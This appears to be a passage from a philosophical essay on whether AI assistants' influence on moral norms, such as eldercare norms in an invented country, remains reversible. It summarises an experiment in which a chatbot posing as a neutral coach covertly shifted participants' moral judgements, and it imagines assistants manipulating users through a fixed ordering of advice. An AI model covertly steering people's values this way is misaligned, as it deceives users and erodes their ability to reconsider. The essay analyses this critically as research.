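Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developers first learn what he approves of, then train the chatbot to maximise it. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Something similar happens to a whole society when the legislature follows public opinion and so is slow to fund home care. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

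There is limited evidence that something like this is already happening. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback between people and language models. In its simulations, this feedback reduced the diversity of people's knowledge and values. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions. The paper describes this as only partial support for its hypothesis. People whose conversations have become less varied may also still be able to reconsider their norms.

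The condition should therefore cover influence that preserves norms as well as influence that changes them. In the invented country, it applies to the assistants of year thirty, which repeat what everyone already thinks about care homes. It would also have applied to priests in year zero if they had taught that home care was beyond question.

Other limits on influence are harder to make even-handed. Carroll and colleagues consider judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it, but object that this gives up on helping people improve beyond where they would have gone anyway. They also consider forbidding any departure from those preferences, and find that this would bar the system from acting at all in most of their examples. Both rules favour whatever would have happened otherwise, because they measure how far people have moved from it. A retained-capacity condition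 doesn't measure that distance, so in principle a society can meet it whether it moves a long way or stays still.

In practice the condition may still favour the old norm. People can preserve the case for home care in books and in the memories of retired nurses, but not the case for an arrangement nobody has thought of. Inspectors will also tend to look where something has changed, so a company whose assistants prevent a better norm from emerging may never have to explain itself.

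### Rival standards

Someone might accept these replies and still prefer causal reversibility as the condition because it is easier to verify and harder to abuse. An inspector can check whether a company has kept last year's version of its assistant and whether the government has a funded plan to revive home care, but it is much harder to check whether people are able to reconsider. Under a capacity condition, a government could also close any newspaper, sect or rival assistant it disliked by claiming that the target was weakening the public's capacity to reconsider, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

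The risk of abuse is serious, and is another reason not to give enforcement to a single authority. But causal reversibility is also open to abuse, as the ruler with the setting showed, and it is harder to verify than it looks. A stored copy of the old assistant proves that the company can withdraw its influence, but a norm held in place by conformity may persist after it does so. Asking companies to keep such copies would still be a sensible precaution, particularly while nobody knows what their systems do to norms.

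Those who judge only the process of change have a different complaint. They see nothing to object to if each family came to prefer care homes by an honest process. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* fit this view. Besides genuine moral learning, they exempt changes of value that follow when an AI corrects a factual misunderstanding or helps a user articulate values she already had.

A norm outlasts the process that produced it, which is a difficulty for a view that looks only at process. A girl born in year twenty never heard the assistants' early reasons, honest or not, but she will inherit the new norm as fully as anyone. For her, a fair process can only mean being able to question what she inherited. Someone who cares about process could accept this and extend Ammann's requirement that people be able to correct a change's course to cover the time after the change is complete. The two views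 would then differ mainly over influences that are improper but leave people's capacity to reconsider the norm intact.

People who judge only whether the new norm is better can also value revisability, as a way of finding better norms. Goldstein and Salib are close to this position, since they defend liberal institutions as the ones they expect to produce the most value. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that seizes power with a 20% chance of achieving half the value of the best possible future, and compare it with a liberal society certain to achieve 45%. The seizure has an expected value of only 10%, so the liberal society is much better. But if the group's chance of success were 95%, the expected value would be 47.5%, and the seizure would be better. Goldstein and Salib doubt that illiberal institutions would do better, but someone who accepts premise 2 would object to the seizure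 even if illiberal institutions did do better.

They also argue that democracy can correct errors even if voters can't identify the best policy in advance, because voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This works well for a recession but less well for a norm, because a norm shift can change what people regard as going badly. If families no longer think a father's wish to die at home matters, they won't vote anyone out for ignoring it.

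Goldstein and Salib doubt that value lock-in matters much when choosing institutions, partly because markets satisfy people's preferences, admirable or not. But if satisfying preferences is the only standard, an influence can meet it by changing what people want to match what is available. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in might be more worrying under theories of welfare in which particular goods, such as friendship, matter regardless of what people prefer.

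The outcome view is most persuasive when the stakes are extreme. Suppose the only way to end a genocide were to broadcast something that made a whole people permanently unable to consider killing their neighbours, or to question why they couldn't. Many of us would want somebody to broadcast it. We could want this and still call the influence illegitimate, as Ammann does of the button that makes everyone peaceful. On this view, legitimacy matters a great deal in deciding what to do, but saving enough lives can outweigh it.

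### Mild manipulation

Suppose the companies in the invented country sincerely prefer care homes, and they set their assistants to always mention a care home first and add a true story about a relieved family. They never say that they chose this order to change people's minds. The newspapers still argue about home care, the retired nurses give talks, and parliament pays for either arrangement. People retain the capacity to reconsider, since any family that wanted to could examine the question in an afternoon.

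Most people who found out would still feel that the companies had done something wrong, so retained capacity is not sufficient for legitimacy. The companies could have varied the order, but they chose a fixed one because it works on people who don't notice it. This answers the objection that all advice has to start somewhere and that putting one true thing before another is too slight to count as manipulation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* shows that a chatbot designed to persuade can move moral judgements in a chosen direction.

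A slight nudge to each person may also be enough to change a norm. In the conformity model, with a steady outside push of 1, the whole population tips towards the new norm once just over a quarter follow it. If the companies' ordering persuaded that many people, the rest would follow because their neighbours had. Most of the country would have changed its practice, though nobody had been manipulated much. A check on individual conversations, like the one in *Who's in Charge?*, might find nothing seriously wrong with any of them.

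The companies' trick shows only that the condition needs other rules alongside it, such as rules against deception and hidden pressure. The condition is unnecessary if an influence can be legitimate even though it takes away people's ability to reconsider, and for minor norms it probably can. If a fashion magazine persuaded a country to stop removing hats indoors, and within fifty years nobody could explain why anyone ever had, few would accuse the magazine of overstepping. The demand should also depend on how much influence someone has. A novelist whose book changes many minds about marriage can't be expected to maintain the case against her own view, but a few companies that advise nearly everybody can do a good deal to maintain the case against theirs.

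The condition is plausibly necessary when influence is powerful enough to shift or freeze norms that seriously affect how people live. The argument from premises 1 to 5 applies fully in these cases, because the people who may later find a mistake have a lot to lose from it and little chance of escaping it by themselves.

Retained capacity also changes what can happen after somebody exposes the manipulation. Suppose a journalist publishes the companies' instructions. The country argues about them for several years, hears the case for home care from people who believe in it, and keeps its care homes. The companies still acted wrongly, and fining them would be reasonable. But the norm now has support that the companies didn't produce by stealth, and citizens can point to the later debate to explain why they accept it. In a country that had lost the capacity, the same documents might cause a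 scandal, but people would have no independent way of deciding whether to keep the norm.

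## How one could check whether a shift is reversible

Everyday life may look the same whether or not a country can still reconsider its norms. In either case, most families may use care homes and few people may argue about it. Checking whether a shift is reversible therefore takes further evidence, and each sense of reversibility needs a different kind.

The best evidence that a norm can be restored is a successful attempt to restore it, with a record of who bore the burden and how long it took. A simple poll measures only whether people now want to go back. Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, come closer to measuring what people would want after reflection. A random sample answers questions, spends a few days with briefing papers, opposing experts and one another, and then answers the questions again. Retained capacity is the hardest to observe, because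 people may have it without using it.

Experiments on AI and moral judgement have mostly measured something simpler, which is whether a change in individuals' judgements lasts.

### What a lasting change shows

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short accounts of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly or a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

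In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. It pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and chose a direction at random for ratings of exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a different chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

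The table gives average ratings for the 26 participants whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions, on different cases.

| What the chatbot tried to do | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgement stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the judgement more lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Nothing (neutral conversation) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Cohen's *d* measures a change in units of the spread of the scores, and 0.8 usually counts as large. For stricter judgements, *d* was 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later (the abstract gives 2.07). For more lenient judgements, it was 0.74 and then 1.04. The researchers describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither group's ratings changed significantly in that time.

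The chatbot had less effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Across both directions, there was a small effect straight after the conversation, but it had disappeared two weeks later. However, people whom the chatbot had made stricter did favour more punishment at two weeks than they had before the conversation. A chatbot might therefore change what people disapprove of without changing what they would do about it.

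The experiment didn't test whether the change was reversible. No session tried to move the ratings back, so we don't know whether ten minutes with an opposing chatbot would have undone the change. The researchers didn't test whether participants could still make the case for their earlier view, or ask whether they would like to return to it. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone while noticing that he is trying to persuade them. The experiment also measured private judgements but not what participants expected of one another.

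A longer version of the study could test all three senses of reversibility, at least for individuals. After the two-week ratings, some participants could talk to a chatbot that argued the other way, to show how easily the change could be undone. Others could write the best case for their original rating without help. The rest could read the chatbot's instructions and the transcripts of their own conversations, which the researchers kept, and say which rating they now wanted to stand by. The three groups' results might differ, and someone who was furious about the instructions might still agree with the chatbot.

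### Change that happens anyway

People's moral answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Sessions were usually about two days apart. Each had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

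On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, relying more on the factor they thought most important. Others kept changing the weight they gave to each factor. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether a person had reconsidered or was tired.

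Suppose 80% of a country favours home care and nobody changes her mind, but on any given day each person has a 10% chance of answering against her settled view. A first poll will find 74% for home care. If a pollster goes back only to those people, about 12% of them will prefer care homes, and he may wrongly think that something is persuading them. If he goes back only to the 26% who preferred care homes, about 35% of them will favour home care, and he may wrongly conclude that the country is returning to its old norm.

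The chatbot experiment faced the same difficulty. The chatbot pushed high first ratings down and low ones up, but ratings tend to move in those directions at the next measurement anyway. The researchers therefore compared the cases it had discussed with neutral cases whose first ratings were on the same side of 5. Straight after the conversation, only the discussed cases had moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the neutral cases that had begun above 5 also fell, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the difference, so some of the lasting change in the lenient direction would probably have happened without the chatbot.

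For a norm, the baseline would have to cover years. The kidney study lasted about two weeks at most and used hypothetical cases, so its figures can't show how much a society's view of filial duty would drift in a decade. One could compare regions where the assistants became popular at different times, but people in one region have relatives in another, and whatever made a region adopt the assistants early may also have made it readier to accept care homes.

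### Four measures of the capacity to reconsider

Each of the following measures mainly concerns one of the four parts of retained capacity (access, skill, freedom and institutions), and each can mislead.

Access could be tested by asking people to state the case for the old norm well enough that its supporters accept it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a test in 2011, the ideological Turing test. In the invented country, a sample of care-home supporters would each write a paragraph defending home care, and families who nurse at home would try to tell these from paragraphs written by other such families. If the judges thought 80% of the genuine paragraphs and 75% of the others were genuine, the case for home care would still be widely understood. Participants would have to write without an assistant, which could otherwise pass the test for them. The test favours fluent writers, and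 someone may reproduce an argument well without finding it at all convincing. It also needs supporters of the old norm as judges, so it cannot be used once none are left, which is when a country has most reason to use it.

Some penalties for dissent are recorded, such as dismissals, prosecutions and lost custody of children. Researchers could also test for penalties by sending employers pairs of job applications that differ only in whether the applicant nurses a parent at home, a method already used to detect racial discrimination. But severe penalties leave few traces. If everybody is too frightened to speak, nobody loses a job for speaking, and the record looks the same as in a country where dissent is safe. Anonymous surveys can help, although frightened people may not believe they are anonymous.

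For skill, a useful measure is the number of independent sources of advice. Simply counting advisers would overstate this, because they may all make the same mistakes. If *n* equally good advisers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their advice is worth about as much as consulting

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five assistants with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. That could happen if several companies trained their systems on similar text or built them on the same underlying model. Researchers can estimate ρ for questions with known answers, such as the rate of falls in care homes. There is no agreed answer to what a son owes his mother, so if five assistants agree about it, they may share a mistake or may all be right.

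One can check whether institutions are working by looking at how long strong evidence against a practice takes to change it. For decades, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available by 1970 would have shown this to be dangerous. Campaigns against it began only around 1990, and they estimated that earlier action might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain alone. The twenty-year delay suggests that something was failing between the evidence and the practice, even though nobody had forbidden people to question the advice.

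A short delay is not always a good sign, because a society that abandons a practice after every alarming headline also responds quickly. One would therefore have to measure how it responds to weak evidence too. Delays may also differ by subject. If the invented country acts on news of infections within a year but has ignored good evidence about loneliness for fifteen, an average of eight years would hide the problem. There may be too few such episodes in a generation to measure these responses reliably.

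Measuring these things could also change them. If a government rewarded companies for their users' scores on the first test, assistants would coach people to recite a paragraph about home care. Ammann's account of how measures narrow attention also applies to measures of open-mindedness. It would be better to use several measures, change them from time to time, and not pay anyone according to the results.

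### Devices that keep a question open

Legislators have long had ways to make their decisions easier to undo. These methods apply to laws, but laws often support moral norms, and some of the methods have been used directly on moral questions.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder on a trial basis. The old law would have returned at the end of July 1970 if both Houses had not voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. The clause protected causal reversibility because hanging would return automatically if Parliament did nothing. It also protected retained capacity, since Parliament had to debate the question again with several years of experience. But a sunset clause puts the burden on those who want to keep the new rule, which would be a serious fault in a law that protected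 people with little political power. A legislature that has renewed a law several times may also stop examining it.

Scheduled review leaves a law in force but requires someone to look at it again. Canada's 2016 assisted dying law provided for a parliamentary committee to review it after about four years, along with the state of palliative care. The committee's final report came in 2023, nearly seven years after the law. Such a review protects people's ability to reconsider the law by giving them a public occasion to hear evidence and objections, which the invented country never had. It doesn't make the old rule easier to restore, and a government can ignore its recommendations.

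Ordinary majority rule also keeps questions open, as long as later majorities can undo what earlier ones decided. The German sociologist Claus Offe argued in the 1980s that majority rule loses some of its authority when later majorities can't do this. The possibility of winning later gives a minority a reason to maintain its arguments, although this does little for groups too small ever to win.

Entrenchment does the reverse and makes certain changes difficult or impossible. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law bans amendments to the principles of human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into federal states. This is a deliberate loss of causal reversibility, because no majority can lawfully amend these principles away, but it protects retained capacity, because people who lost democracy and the rule of law would find it hard to reconsider anything. This defence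 works only for rules that people need to reconsider other rules. A constitution that entrenched care homes in the same way would protect only the views of the generation that wrote it.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on national control over AI, distinguishes authoritative corrigibility from retained option value. Authoritative corrigibility exists if evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction. Retained option value exists if a workable alternative has survived. (Tran uses the term for the surviving alternatives, not for the expected gain from keeping them.) A ministry might have full legal power to leave its cloud provider but be unable to do so without rewriting its software, moving its data and retraining its staff. Another might have several good providers to choose from but no official with the authority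 to switch.

The survival of alternatives corresponds roughly to causal reversibility, and the power to correct belongs to the institutional part of retained capacity. Tran writes about public commitments to technology, not morals, and the comparison fails in one important respect, because nobody has the authority to cancel a norm as a ministry can cancel a contract. The invented country's parliament can decide only what to fund and what to forbid.

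Tran also warns against treating formal arrangements as proof that correction works. Published indicators for the United States, China and France cover resources such as investment and infrastructure, but largely don't measure whether correction works or whether exit is possible. To find out whether a country corrects itself, one would have to trace particular complaints to a decision and then to a change in practice. An inspector could do the same for the care homes by taking twenty serious objections from the past decade and finding out what happened to each.

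### What developers have published

Some AI developers have published rules for their systems that relate to reversibility. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its assistant, Claude, discusses it in two places.

Claude should weigh how severe a possible harm is, "including how reversible or irreversible it is". When someone seeks power, it should also consider the chance of "quasi-permanent entrenchment" and whether elections, courts and a free press can still hold that person to account. The rule about harm bears on causal reversibility because it concerns whether damage can be undone, and the rule about power also bears on retained capacity. But both apply only if Claude recognises something as a harm or a grab for power, and advice that gently moves a country towards care homes doesn't look like either.

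The other place concerns independent thinking. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to encourage people to reason for themselves. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic says, nudging them could affect society far more than one person could, and might lead to "a homogenization of views". These passages bear directly on retained capacity, especially access and skill. The wish to go back appears only indirectly, in a rule that people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. The rule is weakest when that reliance has shaped how they reflect. Businesses that build products on Claude may also switch off the balanced perspectives for some purposes, such as debate practice.

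Another passage could be useful here, although Anthropic wrote it mainly with misuse in mind. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to treat its answer as a policy for all of them. Advising one exhausted daughter to consider a care home may be sensible, but giving the same advice to every daughter who asks may also change what daughters expect of one another.

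Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI in September 2026. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that the code, like Anthropic's document, aims for systems not to deceive users or help with crimes, and adds that they should let a user turn them off. An off switch lets people end the AI's influence, which is one part of causal reversibility, but a norm that people follow out of conformity would remain after the AI was turned off. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbade its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This protects people's access to opposing reasons. If such a rule also bound the company, it would forbid the trick of always mentioning a care home first.

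A published rule is evidence of what a company intends, but its systems may behave differently. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the constitution, Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. Neerav Kingsland, who works at the company's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude follows it all the time. The people Claude advises also cannot amend the constitution. At the same event, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic accepts the document is not a constitution in the legal sense of one that derives from the governed.

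Outsiders could check some of this. Each year, a university could send the leading AI assistants the same thousand questions from families about ageing parents, and count how often the answers mentioned the parent's own wishes, the strain on carers or the case for staying at home. If rival assistants' answers became more alike, or one consideration gradually disappeared, the public would learn of it before the norm had finished changing. The test would not cover what an assistant tells someone whose history it has known for years. Researchers would also have to consider whether the answers were converging because the evidence had improved.
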